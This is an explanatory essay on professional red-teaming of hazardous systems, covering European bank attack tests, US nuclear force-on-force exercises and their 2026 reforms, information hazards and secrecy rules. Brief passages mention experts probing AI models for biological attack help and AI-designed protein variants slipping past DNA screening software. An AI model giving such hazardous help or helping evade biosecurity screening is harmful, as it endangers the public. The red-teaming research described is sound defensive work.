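# Professional Red-Teaming of Hazardous Systems: Objectives, Secrecy and the Dispute over Publishing Results

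## What a professional red team does

A red team is a group authorised to act as an adversary against a system so that its owner or regulator learns how well the system holds. Red teams break into banks' computer networks, stage mock assaults on nuclear plants, carry simulated weapons through airport checkpoints, order dangerous DNA from the companies that make it, and try to get artificial intelligence (AI) models to give hazardous help. A finding is a weakness that the team reveals, together with the evidence for it. Owners need findings to repair their defences, but an attacker could use the same findings to get past them, so anyone who commissions a red team must also decide who may see the results.

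The *red team* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives much the same definition, describing people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" in order to improve the defence. The University at Albany's glossary (2019) adds that somebody has to measure the outputs and use them. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, uses the term more broadly to include three kinds of group: surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates who attack an organisation's own plans, and boards of experienced people who offer independent judgement. A reviewer for NDU Press (2017), otherwise full of praise for Micah Zenko's 2015 book on red teams, complained of "a small problem of definitions". For reactors, airports and DNA suppliers, the relevant meaning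 is the surrogate adversary.

Militaries were red-teaming before the practice had that name. The Defense Science Board's historical cases include war games that the US Naval War College played between 1923 and 1935. They showed that aircraft carriers could act independently of battleships, and they influenced which ships the navy bought. In May 1942 the Japanese navy gamed its coming attack on Midway, and the presiding admiral set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against his side. When someone asked how the carriers would respond if an enemy carrier force appeared on their flank, the staff had only a vague answer. An enemy carrier force did appear there during the battle. Sixty years later the organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military experiment, promised the opposing force some freedom of action and then arranged events so that it had none. A programme that the US Navy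 set up in the early 1970s lasted longer. It looked for weaknesses the Soviet Union could exploit against American missile submarines, and it was still running three decades later.

Intelligence work has a related tradition of competing analysis. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld reviewed the data US agencies already had on foreign missiles and reached different conclusions about the threat. Zenko would probably call the commission a "B team". According to the summary of his book in the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Red Team*, a B team offers a rival analysis from the policymaker's own side, whereas a red team takes the enemy's point of view. Zhang and Gronvall (2020), in *Red Teaming the Biological Sciences for Deliberate Threats*, favour the enemy's point of view partly because it avoids mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an adversary thinks like the analyst. The Defense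 Science Board, however, listed mirror-imaging among the ways red teams themselves fail.

### Audits, inspections, penetration tests and bug hunts

An auditor compares an organisation's records and practices with a written standard. A safety inspector checks that equipment, procedures and staff meet rules meant to prevent accidents, and the faults involved, such as a worn valve, do not adapt to avoid detection. A red team starts with an outcome an enemy might want, such as damaging a reactor core or obtaining a parcel of toxin DNA, and looks for a way to achieve it, including ways the rule-writers never thought of. A site can therefore follow its security plan in full and still fail the exercise.

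The Defense Science Board wanted to keep red-teaming separate from oversight, and wrote in a draft memorandum for the Secretary of Defense that "red teams are not an oversight function". Civil nuclear power in the United States is an exception. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) classes its mock assaults as inspections of the companies it licenses.

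The rules that the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Commission have written for banks draw the clearest line between a red team and a penetration test. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), penetration testers give a detailed account of technical flaws, often in a single system, while a red team simulates a whole attack on an organisation's people, procedures and technology. The terms still overlap, because the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets out how large banks must undergo these simulated attacks, calls them "threat-led penetration testing".

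Professional red-team testers work under contract, and the owner of the system can choose them. The European Commission requires an outside red team testing a bank to have a manager with at least five years' experience, at least two more testers with two years each, and five references from earlier work. It also forbids the team to disclose the results without permission. In a public bug hunt, by contrast, the owner invites anybody to look for flaws, usually in software, and rewards those who report them. Participants choose their own targets, and the owner has little say over who learns of a flaw first.

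### The parties, and one exercise from start to finish

Four parties take part. The sponsor, usually the owner or a regulator, commissions the exercise and has the power to act on the results. The red team attacks the system. The defenders, called the "blue team" in NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, protect it under set rules and in realistic conditions. The control team consists of the few people who know about the exercise in advance, run it safely and can stop it.

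The European Commission wants the control team to be as small as possible but senior enough to reach the management board. Some of its members must be among the people to whom alarms are escalated, so that if the defenders detect the intruders and prepare to call the police, someone can stop the call, preferably without revealing the test. In a mock assault on a nuclear plant, by contrast, the guards who take part know that it is an exercise, because the plant uses a separate force for it and keeps its normal security force on duty against real attackers.

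A test under the ECB framework shows how the parties work together. Bank failures seldom kill anyone, but the whole procedure is public. Where the framework and European law differ, the law prevails (ECB, 2025). The authority sends the bank a confidential notice, and the bank then has six months to prepare. It appoints the control team, picks a code name, assesses the risks, and hires the testers, as well as specialists who study who might attack it. The bank also chooses which critical functions to test, as a rule of thumb no more than ten. The control team sets at least one "flag", an objective that the red team must try to reach, for each system that supports those functions.

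The intelligence specialists typically need about four weeks to gather their material. They write at least three attack scenarios, including one against the availability of a service, one against the integrity of data and one against confidentiality. The red team turns these into a plan in two or three weeks, and the control team and the authority's test manager approve it. The attack then lasts at least twelve weeks, with weekly progress meetings. If the red team gets stuck, the control team may give it a "leg-up", for instance access to an internal network, on the reasoning that a real attacker would have more time and fewer scruples. The control team can halt the test at any time if it risks causing real damage.

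When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders what has been going on. The red team delivers its report within four weeks, and the defenders have until the tenth week to add their own account. The two teams then go through the attack step by step and discuss what else it could have achieved. Once the authority has assessed the reports, the bank has eight weeks to produce a summary and a repair plan, which gives the root cause of each shortcoming, the remedy, the expected date and the staff responsible. The authority signs an attestation that the bank ran the test properly, but the bank does not pass or fail. A test that uses all its preparation time takes about fourteen months from the first letter to the repair plan, and banks normally repeat the exercise every three years.

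### Forms of exercise

Few red-team exercises look exactly like the bank's. The main forms differ in how close the attackers come to the live system.

- In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an attack instead of staging it, as when NRC specialists run attack scenarios over a mock-up of a reactor site to examine how many defenders there are and where they stand.
- A force-on-force exercise is a simulated armed attack on a nuclear site, in which a mock adversary force tries to reach the safety equipment and the site's guards try to stop it.
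- A covert test is one whose subjects do not know it is happening. Khan and Thorat (2026), in *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, describe one in which researchers, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered DNA for ricin and the 1918 influenza virus and received it from most of the suppliers, a result whose meaning the suppliers' trade body disputes.
- In a laboratory or computer study, researchers attack the defence away from live operations. When Wittmann and colleagues tried AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins on the software that screens DNA orders, the variants got past at least one program in every case, and a later patch caught 97% of them.
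- In expert probing of an AI model, specialists try to draw dangerous help from the model, as Mouton and colleagues did in a large exercise on planning biological attacks.

Attacks on live systems give the most convincing evidence and carry the most risk. The ECB warns that its own tests can crash critical systems or lose data, and a mistake at a reactor or in a virus laboratory could do far more harm.

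### Findings as information hazards

A red team's finding often describes a weakness in one installation during one period, and that weakness may still be open. An ordinary research result usually describes something general, other scientists can repeat the work, and the result gains value as more people learn of it. Suppose a bank's testers break in during the first week of their attack. Testing continues for eleven more weeks, the reports and joint review can take another ten, and the repair plan can take eight more. That adds up to about seven months before the plan is due, plus whatever time the authority needs to assess the reports, and the plan may only set dates for the repairs. The ECB lets the control team start fixing a critical flaw at once, but a less urgent one can stay open throughout.

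Repairs may also be incomplete. The patch that caught 97% of the AI-designed variants missed 3%, and a supplier that never installed it would be no safer than before. A finding about a widely used tool is in this respect more like a finding in ordinary science, because it applies in many places and no single owner can make it obsolete.

This danger is called an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguishes several types. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a capable developer who can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent possibility, even one already in print, because an attacker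 with many options gains from knowing which to try. Red teams are paid to identify such possibilities. Bostrom observes that the better defenders concentrate on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy.

Bostrom catalogued these harms but left open how common they are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. Calling a finding an information hazard therefore gives a reason for caution, which other reasons may outweigh. Secrecy also has hazards, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is valuable.

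Owners have another reason to keep findings private. The Defense Science Board listed leaks among the typical causes of red-team failure, because decision-makers stop trusting a team that takes its findings to outsiders. This argument concerns candour inside an organisation, so it would apply even if no attacker ever read the leak. Owners can also use it to withhold findings that are merely embarrassing.

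### Four things an owner can withhold

"Keeping the results secret" can mean several things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. An owner or regulator can withhold:

- the existence of a test: that one is planned, under way or complete;
- its outcome: whether the defence held, or how often it failed;
- its details: what the weakness was and how the red team reached it;
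- its data: the logs, sequences, transcripts or other raw records from which someone could check or repeat the work.

Keeping an exercise's existence secret mostly protects the test. The European Commission reasons that security staff who knew of an exercise would be more alert than usual, which would make the result misleading. This secrecy can be partial. The NRC announces that every US nuclear power plant faces a mock assault every three years, but does not disclose the schedule or the sites. The need for surprise ends with the exercise. The reason to withhold the other three is that an attacker could use them, and it applies for as long as the weakness exists.

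Authorities and researchers already release some of the four while withholding others. The attestation that closes a European bank test records the dates, the functions in scope and whether the bank used its own testers, but not whether the attack succeeded. Khan and Thorat describe a study of BLAST, a standard program for comparing genetic sequences, in which some results were published. The researchers reported that on average 34% of the program's results wrongly flagged a match to a dangerous sequence, but they withheld the most dangerous data, the cases in which it had missed one, citing an information hazard. The ECB also lets authorities share anonymised lessons from bank tests, so that other banks can learn about a kind of weakness without learning which bank had it.

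Data and details are usually the most useful to an attacker, but publishing only the outcome is not always safe. Bostrom notes that just showing that something is possible can help someone set out to repeat it. How much an outcome helps attackers depends on whether they already suspected the weakness and how hard it is to find again.

People can combine the main positions on red-team results in many ways. For example, a person can consistently want a test's outcome published and its data kept secret. Some people would withhold results because they expect attackers to gain more from them than defenders and the public would. Others would publish because they expect owners to leave weaknesses unrepaired when nobody outside can see them. A third group would release results late or only to vetted people, which depends on owners repairing weaknesses before attackers find them and on the vetted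 people keeping the results secret. A fourth group thinks nobody should run certain exercises, because the exercise or the knowledge it creates could cause the harm that the defence exists to prevent.

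## Building an exercise around a decision

A red-team exercise can improve a decision only if someone is prepared to act differently depending on the result. A sponsor can check this beforehand by writing down who will decide, what attacker the red team will play, what will count as the defence holding or failing, and what the decision-maker will do in each case. If the planned action is the same either way, the exercise may still train the guards, but it won't change the decision.

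The objective "test the security of the plant" leaves open who needs the answer, what exactly is being tested and what will be done with the result. A usable objective for an imaginary plant might be to tell the regulator's director of security whether a specified number of attackers with specified weapons can reach a specified set of safety equipment. If they can, the plant posts extra guards the same day and proposes a permanent repair within 90 days. If they cannot, it keeps its present security plan until the next exercise.

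Agreeing in advance on the action a result will trigger is probably the easiest step to skip. Once everyone knows the result, the people who would have to pay for repairs have a reason to call the scenario unrealistic, and sometimes they will be right. If the parties agree on the action first, they argue about realism before they know whom the argument will favour. This makes the response somewhat rigid. A dead radio or a careless umpire could trigger an expensive one, so a sponsor also needs a category for exercises that were themselves faulty.

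Two of the Defense Science Board's historical cases each lacked one of these parts. The Midway game had no outcome measure that the presiding admiral would respect, and Millennium Challenge 2002 had no adversary with real freedom to act. The board also warned that a red team can fail by losing its independence, or by working so far from the decision-maker that nobody uses its findings. Avoiding both failures is difficult because the people closest to a decision usually have a stake in the answer.

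Sponsors differ in how firmly they tie results to actions. A European bank cannot fail its test, but it must give the authority a repair plan with dates. Covert tests at airports and the tests AI developers run before releasing a model also raise the question of who must act on a result. The mock assaults on US nuclear plants are the best case to study in detail because the NRC has described the procedure publicly and is now changing it.

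### The attacker and the target

Congress made force-on-force exercises a legal duty in 2005. The law, quoted in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), requires the Commission to conduct security evaluations that include these exercises at least once every three years. The exercises must simulate the design basis threat as far as practicable, and the Commission must mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the result.

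The design basis threat is the official description of the attacker a facility must be able to defeat. It covers the adversary's characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025. A power plant must be able to stop sabotage that would release radiation. Two fuel facilities that handle highly enriched uranium must also be able to stop thieves. The commission keeps the details of the threat from the public.

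Defining the attacker also divides responsibility. Lyman (2019) explains in *Update on the Decline of the NRC's Security Inspection Program* that the plant's owner is fully responsible for defeating the design basis threat, which is the attacker the NRC describes. An owner whose guards lose to this attacker has fallen short of a legal duty, but an owner whose guards would lose only to a stronger one has not, even though the consequences for people living nearby might be similar. The exercise therefore tests the plant against the NRC's description of the threat but doesn't test whether that description is severe enough.

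The outcome is measured against a target set, which is a minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose complete loss would probably lead to serious damage to the reactor core, or would uncover the spent fuel in its storage pool. The mock attackers try to "destroy" every element of a chosen set, and the guards try to stop them. Umpires can observe whether the attackers succeed, so nobody has to estimate how much radiation would have escaped or how many people it would have harmed.

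### From planning week to exercise week

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Background on NRC's Force-on-Force Program*, an enclosure to the staff paper, describes the procedure before this year's changes. After preparing in the office, NRC inspectors spend a first week at the plant, called planning week, touring the site, studying its written defence strategy and talking through attacks in tabletop drills. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command.

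The inspectors give the scenarios to the mock adversary force, which writes a detailed account of its mission. The plant receives the account once the inspectors approve it. Plant staff then prepare the timetable and instructions for the exercise controllers, who act as umpires. Some people on the defenders' side therefore know the scenario beforehand, much as a bank's control team does.

The inspectors return two weeks later. From 2027 the gap will be three weeks, a change the NRC made after outside feedback. The attackers use the time to rehearse. The plant can use it to object that some part of a scenario is unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design basis threat. A sponsor should want to have this argument about realism before the exercise produces a result, although it also lets the plant bargain for an easier test.

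During exercise week, the mock adversary force attacks the plant, using electronic equipment in place of live weapons and explosives. The inspectors watch the exercise, then watch the plant's own review to see whether staff recognise what went wrong. They also check that the plant has entered each deficiency into its system for tracking repairs.

To guard against conflicts of interest, the NRC used a mock adversary force separate from the plant's guards, supplied standard laser equipment through the Department of Energy, and had its own inspectors write the scenarios. The adversary force's separation was never complete, because the industry manages both of the forces used. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, administers one, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra administer the other. NRC inspectors and the military advisers supervise both. The scenarios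 were therefore the part of the test that the NRC controlled most fully.

### What follows from a failure

In 2025 the NRC sorted exercises into four categories:

- An effective exercise was one in which the guards carried out the approved defence strategy successfully.
- A marginal one was a partial loss: the guards saved the target set as a whole, but the attackers reached some of its elements first.
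- An ineffective one was a failure of the strategy. The NRC's background paper describes the attackers as having destroyed or compromised the entire target set, in simulation.
- An indeterminate one was an exercise that some anomaly had distorted too badly to judge, such as a serious mistake by the controllers.

After an exercise exposes a significant deficiency, the NRC reviews it promptly, and the plant puts any temporary measures needed in place, then works on a permanent correction. An ineffective exercise also leads to a formal inspection finding, which the NRC grades by colour from green, for very low significance, through white and yellow to red. The more serious colours can bring further inspections and, in extreme cases, an order to shut the plant down.

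Every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 received a green finding, which the NRC considers to need no further action once the plant has corrected the problem. Even a simulated attack that reached everything it needed to damage a reactor therefore carried the lowest formal penalty on the scale. The penalty may be low partly because the plant repairs the weakness quickly and no real attack took place. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says industry pressure led the NRC, when it revised its grading in 2012, to let good performance in other areas of security offset a poor exercise. The programme did set its response in advance, but that response was mild, and its force came mostly from the duty to repair and the embarrassment of losing.

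### The results for 2025

The NRC carried out 18 force-on-force inspections in 2025, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel facility. Two exercises per inspection would have made 36, but weather prevented two and a lapse in government funding prevented another. Of the 33 exercises that went ahead, 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective.

Two failures in 33 exercises is a rate of 6.1%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 20.2%. If the marginal exercise also counts as a failure, the rate is 9.1%, with an interval of 1.9% to 24.3%. These calculations treat the exercises as independent, each with the same chance of failure. But most came in pairs, with both attacks testing the same site's defences, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider.

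The share of inspected sites with a failure was either 5.6% or 11.1%, because the public report does not specify whether the two ineffective exercises happened at one site or two. These figures roughly match the estimate in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) that five to ten per cent of plants fail each year.

Counts this small are weak evidence of a trend. The NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises in the eight years from 2018, and never more than two in one year. Suppose the underlying rate doubled, from an average of one a year to two. If failures occur at random, about two-thirds of years would still have two or fewer, and nobody could tell from a single year's total that the rate had changed.

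Neither the 6.1% nor its interval estimates the chance that a real attack would succeed. The inspectors have studied the site and target its possible weaknesses, which makes failure more likely than in an ordinary attack. But the plant has weeks of notice and its defenders are sent a mission plan, which makes failure less likely. Real attackers could also be weaker or stronger than the design basis threat. Safety pauses and simulated weapons distort events in ways that could favour either side. Losing a simulated target set also does not mean that radiation would be released, since plant operators might still prevent it.

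The figure has a narrower use in showing how often plants' defences fell short under one fairly consistent set of rules, which a regulator needs to know to decide where to require repairs. It would also give some warning of a large decline if the rules stayed the same.

### The changes of 2026

The rules are changing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its security rules and make them responsive to credible risks. The NRC's staff responded in February 2026 with a plan to cut direct hours of routine security inspection by roughly half. Three of the plan's proposals concerned how force-on-force exercises work.

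The first was to hold two NRC-run exercises during a single visit every three years. In January, the agency had just switched to running one exercise itself and observing another run by the plant. The staff argued that a single exercise can end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack. Suppose a plant's guards would lose one in five of the attacks the NRC might stage. They would pass one exercise 80% of the time and two in a row 64% of the time, assuming independent results, so adding a second exercise improves the test but still leaves it weak.

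The second proposal was to abolish the labels "effective" and "ineffective", along with the automatic finding when a plant lost an exercise. Inspectors would still assess other deficiencies, and the plant would still have to correct whatever went wrong. The staff thought the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, and noted that simulations and time-outs can skew performance. Savings were a minor consideration, since the change would save only about two hours of paperwork per case.

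Under the third, a plant could choose to write its own scenario. The NRC would select the target sets, the general lines of attack and the features of the design basis threat to include. The plant would turn these into a detailed attack, which the NRC would have to approve. The staff expected most, if not all, plants to choose this option. They borrowed the idea partly from emergency-preparedness drills, where plants already develop the scenarios. The comparison is imperfect because a competent attacker, unlike an accident, looks for the weakest point in a defence.

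The staff also told the commissioners of two changes that did not need a vote. They planned to evaluate a scoring system that the industry would develop to limit how many features of the design basis threat one scenario could combine. They would also stop staging certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, and rely on other inspections to look for weaknesses against those tactics. Both changes might remove artificial contests that teach little, but they also limit what the simulated adversary can do. The staff acknowledged that people might think the exercises no longer tested the full threat.

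The commissioners went further than the staff had recommended. In *Staff Requirements* (2026), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission memorandum dated April 2, they approved the new treatment of outcomes and the larger role for plants, but limited the NRC to one exercise of its own per inspection. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the agency is to stop running exercises and instead observe a single one that the plant conducts. The staff must present a transition plan by June 2028.

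| | Through 2025 | 2026–2028 | After 2028, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises the NRC runs at each plant every three years | Two | One | None |
| Plant-run exercises the NRC observes | One | One | One |
| Author of the scenario in the main exercise | NRC | Plant, if it chooses, with NRC approval | Plant; the NRC's part is still to be settled |
| Mock attackers and laser equipment | Industry-managed attackers under NRC supervision; NRC equipment | Same arrangement | A move away from NRC-provided attackers and equipment |
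| Formal outcome labels | Yes | Being phased out | None |

### The reasons for the change

The industry had asked for this outcome. According to NRC staff, NEI wrote in March 2025 to propose that plants write scenarios for NRC-run exercises. It wrote again in July to recommend ending NRC-run exercises at operating plants, and in September to repeat that recommendation, with plant-written scenarios as a fallback. Industry representatives told the staff that oversight should emphasise improvements to a plant's strategy rather than "pass/fail" outcomes. Some regarded the staff's proposal for two NRC exercises as a step backwards and an increase in oversight.

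In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), Jeremy Groom, acting director of the NRC's reactor regulation office, defended the changes. He argued that plants know their own buildings better than the NRC does, so their involvement should make scenarios more realistic, and that without labels, both sides could concentrate on what they might learn. He also said the agency would never give the plants full control and would still choose the target.

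The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) argues more broadly that, after 25 years of experience, inspectors can concentrate on the activities that matter most and use about half the resources. Inspectors based at each plant will keep monitoring its daily security.

Groom's point about learning deserves some weight. When a loss brings a formal finding, a plant has reason to contest the scenario and less reason to volunteer a weakness it has noticed. The European bank tests also omit a pass mark, but their testers are supposed to be independent of the people they test. Groom's point supports dropping the score, but it doesn't justify letting a plant run its own test.

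### The conflict-of-interest objection

Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, is the most persistent critic of the second choice. In the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he compared the future exercises to professional wrestling, arguing that plant managers and staff would run the whole event while the NRC watched passively.

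The history behind his objection begins in 1991, when the NRC started staging mock assaults. Lyman recounts that by 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that at 27 of those tested (47%) the guards failed to stop the attackers from simulating a meltdown, even though owners had strengthened their security beforehand. The NRC ended the programme that summer, which Lyman attributes to industry pressure. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent, and the agency restored the programme after the dispute reached the press.

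The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC observed. Orrik dissented again, calling this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman believes the agency was about to adopt the proposal when the attacks of September 11, 2001 made weaker security politically unacceptable. Four years later, Congress passed a law requiring the exercises every three years.

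The 47% and the 6.1% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of plants and the second a share of exercises, and because both the threat and the rules changed in between. But even the higher site-based figure for 2025, 11.1%, is far below 47%, and Lyman accepts that security has improved a great deal. The NRC takes the improvement as evidence that plants' programmes have matured enough to need less supervision, while Lyman attributes it to independent testing.

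The NRC's own staff supply some evidence for Lyman. The agency's background paper reports that exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in security plans and other documents, and that inspectors still find deficiencies at plants that have been through many exercises. The staff's main paper lists drawbacks of plant-written scenarios, including uneven quality and a perception that the NRC's oversight had become less direct.

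The problem goes beyond perception. A plant that writes and runs its own test must pay for repairs if it loses, which gives it a motive to choose an attack it can defeat. Even honest staff may choose such an attack, because people who designed a defence tend to think of the attacks they designed it against. This is similar to the mirror-imaging that red teams are supposed to prevent. Groom is right that insiders know where a plant is vulnerable, and an insider who wanted to beat the defence would write a very good scenario. The weak point in the argument is that plant staff may not want to. Until 2028, the NRC's choice of targets and its power of approval should limit the damage. After that, much depends on a plan that the staff have yet to write.

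Comparing two kinds of exercise would help assess the objection. Since 2014 the NRC has run its own exercises and observed others that plants ran themselves, often at the same plants. The objection would be much weaker if both kinds exposed weaknesses at similar rates. The commissioners would have a strong reason to reconsider, however, if guards nearly always won the exercises their employers organised but sometimes lost the NRC's. Neither the staff's papers nor the commissioners' memorandum includes this comparison. The transition plan would be a natural place for it, though without outcome labels people would first have to agree on how to count a loss.

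Lyman also thinks the change violates the law. The statute requires the Commission to conduct evaluations that include force-on-force exercises, which arguably leaves room for the plant to stage the exercise itself. The duty to mitigate conflicts of interest looks harder to satisfy. The Commission may judge what mitigation is necessary and appropriate, but the NRC acknowledges that it uses none of its three safeguards when it observes a plant's own exercise. Replacing them with other safeguards would make the change easier to defend legally and the exercises more believable.

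### A figure the public will lose

Dropping the labels also changes what people outside the NRC can learn. The agency already withholds the details of exercises, but the public version of its yearly report to Congress lists the number in each category. Readers could see that two exercises were ineffective in 2025 and none in 2024. The NRC's staff warned that the report would need a new format because nobody would formally determine outcomes. The law still requires an unclassified account of the results, so the public should still get some description, but it may not include a number that readers can compare with earlier years.

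Groom expected the new treatment of outcomes to begin within months of the April decision, so 2025 may be the last full year with comparable figures. Losing them is a modest loss, since a count of two out of 33 can establish little. But a continuous series would be most useful now, to help judge the effect of the NRC handing more of the exercise to the plants. If failures fell after 2028, the cause could be better guards or easier attacks, but outsiders would not have the figures to see that failures had fallen.

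In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) also proposed changing what counts as a failure. Plants would have to prevent releases of radiation above set doses, whereas the current aim is to prevent serious core damage and sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC said this would suit new reactor designs, some of which have no conventional core, and that existing plants could comply by continuing to prevent core damage. Lyman objects that guards could then fail to stop a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the NRC would not count it as radiological sabotage because the projected doses to the public would fall within the limits.

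The same proposal would cut the required tactical drills from four a year to two and have each guard take part in a force-on-force exercise once every three years instead of annually. Each plant would still hold at least one full exercise a year. The NRC justified the reductions by citing the record of mature training programmes. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule would remove unnecessary burdens "without compromising security", according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026). The public comment period closed on July 27.

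In September Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the congressional panels that fund the NRC, wrote to Nieh about the whole programme of reform. In their letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, they asked for the analysis behind each change, the commissioners' votes and any formal dissents by staff. They also asked what level of performance would lead the agency to restore a requirement it had removed. In April the commissioners had told staff to adjust oversight promptly if they saw "significant declines or adverse trends", but had set no threshold.

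## Keeping the exercise and its findings secret

Before a red-team exercise, the sponsor hides the plan mainly from the defenders, to protect the test. Afterwards, the sponsor protects the system by hiding the findings from attackers, while the defenders are now the people who most need to read them. A safeguard that works for one purpose can be useless for the other. For example, encrypting an exercise plan keeps it from a spy but doesn't stop a supervisor from forwarding it to a guard.

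The most detailed public rules on keeping both the exercise and its findings secret are the European ones for banks and other financial firms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, a 2022 EU law on how these firms must withstand computer failures and attacks, is binding, as are the technical standards the European Commission issued under it in 2025. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework is guidance on carrying out the tests the law requires.

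### Who may know before a test

Secrecy begins before the test. Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers the large banks that the ECB supervises directly, each bank names a single point of contact to be told of a coming test. This person is usually the head of information security, risk or technology, or someone who reports to one of them, and later joins the control team. A letter to the whole security department would reach some of the people whose alertness the test is meant to measure.

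The European Commission limits knowledge of the test to the control team, the bank's management body, the testers, the intelligence specialists and the authority. Other employees may learn of it only if there is a compelling reason and the authority's test managers agree first. If a supplier runs one of the bank's critical systems, someone from the supplier may need to join the control team, but the supplier's security staff count as defenders and must not find out.

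Members of the control team may sign non-disclosure agreements, and everyone involved refers to the bank by a code name. The code name is meant to keep an employee who sees a stray calendar entry from recognising a test, and a thief who steals a report from learning at once which bank it describes. Its protection of a stolen report is fairly weak, because the machine names and network addresses in the report may identify the bank anyway.

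The control team's job is hardest when somebody notices the attack. Suppose a security analyst spots the testers in the sixth week of twelve. Telling the analyst that it is a test would spoil the remaining six weeks, but saying nothing could lead the bank to warn the police or other banks about an attack that isn't real. The control team has to stop the alarm from spreading and propose a way to continue in secret, which the test managers must approve. If there is no way to do so, the testers and defenders can finish the exercise together as a last resort. In one version, called "catch-and-release", the defenders detect the testers, who then resume the attack. The bank still learns something, but it no longer finds out whether its staff would have noticed the next step unprompted.

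When the control team suspects a leak, it must tell the test manager immediately. The European Central Bank can then end the test and require the bank to repeat it, or refuse the attestation that the bank needs to show it has met its legal duty. These penalties give banks a reason to prevent leaks, but also to hide them, since an honest report could waste months of the bank's work. The test manager's weekly contact with the control team should make concealment harder, though probably not impossible.

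### Vetting the testers

Because a successful red team learns how to rob the bank, outside testers must meet requirements for experience and references, supply their CVs and certifications, and carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. The bank shows this evidence to the authority before signing a contract, and must not sign if the authority finds the testers unsuitable. The intelligence specialists must always come from outside the bank, and must not help to defend its network at the same time. If they work for the same company as the testers, the company must keep the two groups apart. A bank that cannot find fully qualified people may hire others in exceptional circumstances, provided it reduces the added risk and records how it did so.

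The largest banks must use outside testers. Other firms may sometimes use their own employees, but the ECB discourages this because employees know what the firm's alarms can detect, and most real attackers would not. Employees may also be more likely to reveal the test to their colleagues, but outside testers leave knowing the firm's weaknesses.

Most of these criteria measure competence, and a competent tester can still be dishonest, so much depends on the contract. It should hold the testers to confidentiality standards at least as strict as the bank's own and require them to destroy data and report any breach. It should also forbid bribing, threatening or blackmailing employees, even though real criminals might try these methods.

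### Records, the debrief and deletion

The exercise produces dangerous records before the attack starts. The intelligence specialists' report covers any staff passwords they have found, software with known weaknesses, information about the bank for sale on criminal markets and, where relevant, ways into its buildings. The bank must therefore decide at the outset which encrypted email, online data rooms and messaging services everyone will use.

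During the attack, the testers log every action. The log lets the defenders reconstruct events later, but it is also a tested set of instructions for attacking the bank. The ECB requires controls on who may read or share the final reports and how long anyone may keep them. Test managers can also ask for a version without sensitive details such as machine names. An authority that asks for less detail is probably protecting itself as well as the bank, since attackers would want an archive of full reports on many banks.

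The two purposes can conflict during a test. If the testers find a flaw that puts the bank in imminent danger, employees who don't know about the test may have to fix it. The European Central Bank wants the control team to be completely open about the flaw but to reveal no more than necessary about how the testers found it.

After the attack, the red team gives the defenders a full report of the objectives it reached and missed, the routes that worked and failed, and the underlying causes. The defenders respond with what they detected at each step and the log entries that prove it. The two sides may then use the live systems to try attacks that the testers never completed. None of this would be possible if the report were heavily censored, so the debrief has to be fully detailed and limited to a small audience.

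Finally, the testers must erase the passwords and other secrets they obtained, shut down the channels through which they controlled the bank's machines, and remove any malicious software. The ECB prefers that they wait until after the joint review, because the defenders may need to see what the testers left behind. Backups made during the test need separate attention because they may contain the testers' tools, and restoring one months later could bring those tools back.

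The European Commission sets no deadline for the bank to destroy its own reports, or for anyone to consider publishing them. Keeping them for a while is sensible, because another test normally follows in three years and the bank will want to know whether an old weakness has returned. But a report on weaknesses the bank repaired long ago can stay secret indefinitely simply because nobody has a duty to look at it again.

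### The American secrecy categories

In the United States, the legal protection for a finding depends heavily on the kind of site it concerns. Three legal categories matter most for reactors, airports and weapons plants.

| Category | What it covers | Who may see it | Penalty for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Information | Detailed security measures for civil nuclear plants and materials | Authorised people with a need to know, normally after a background check | Civil and criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act |
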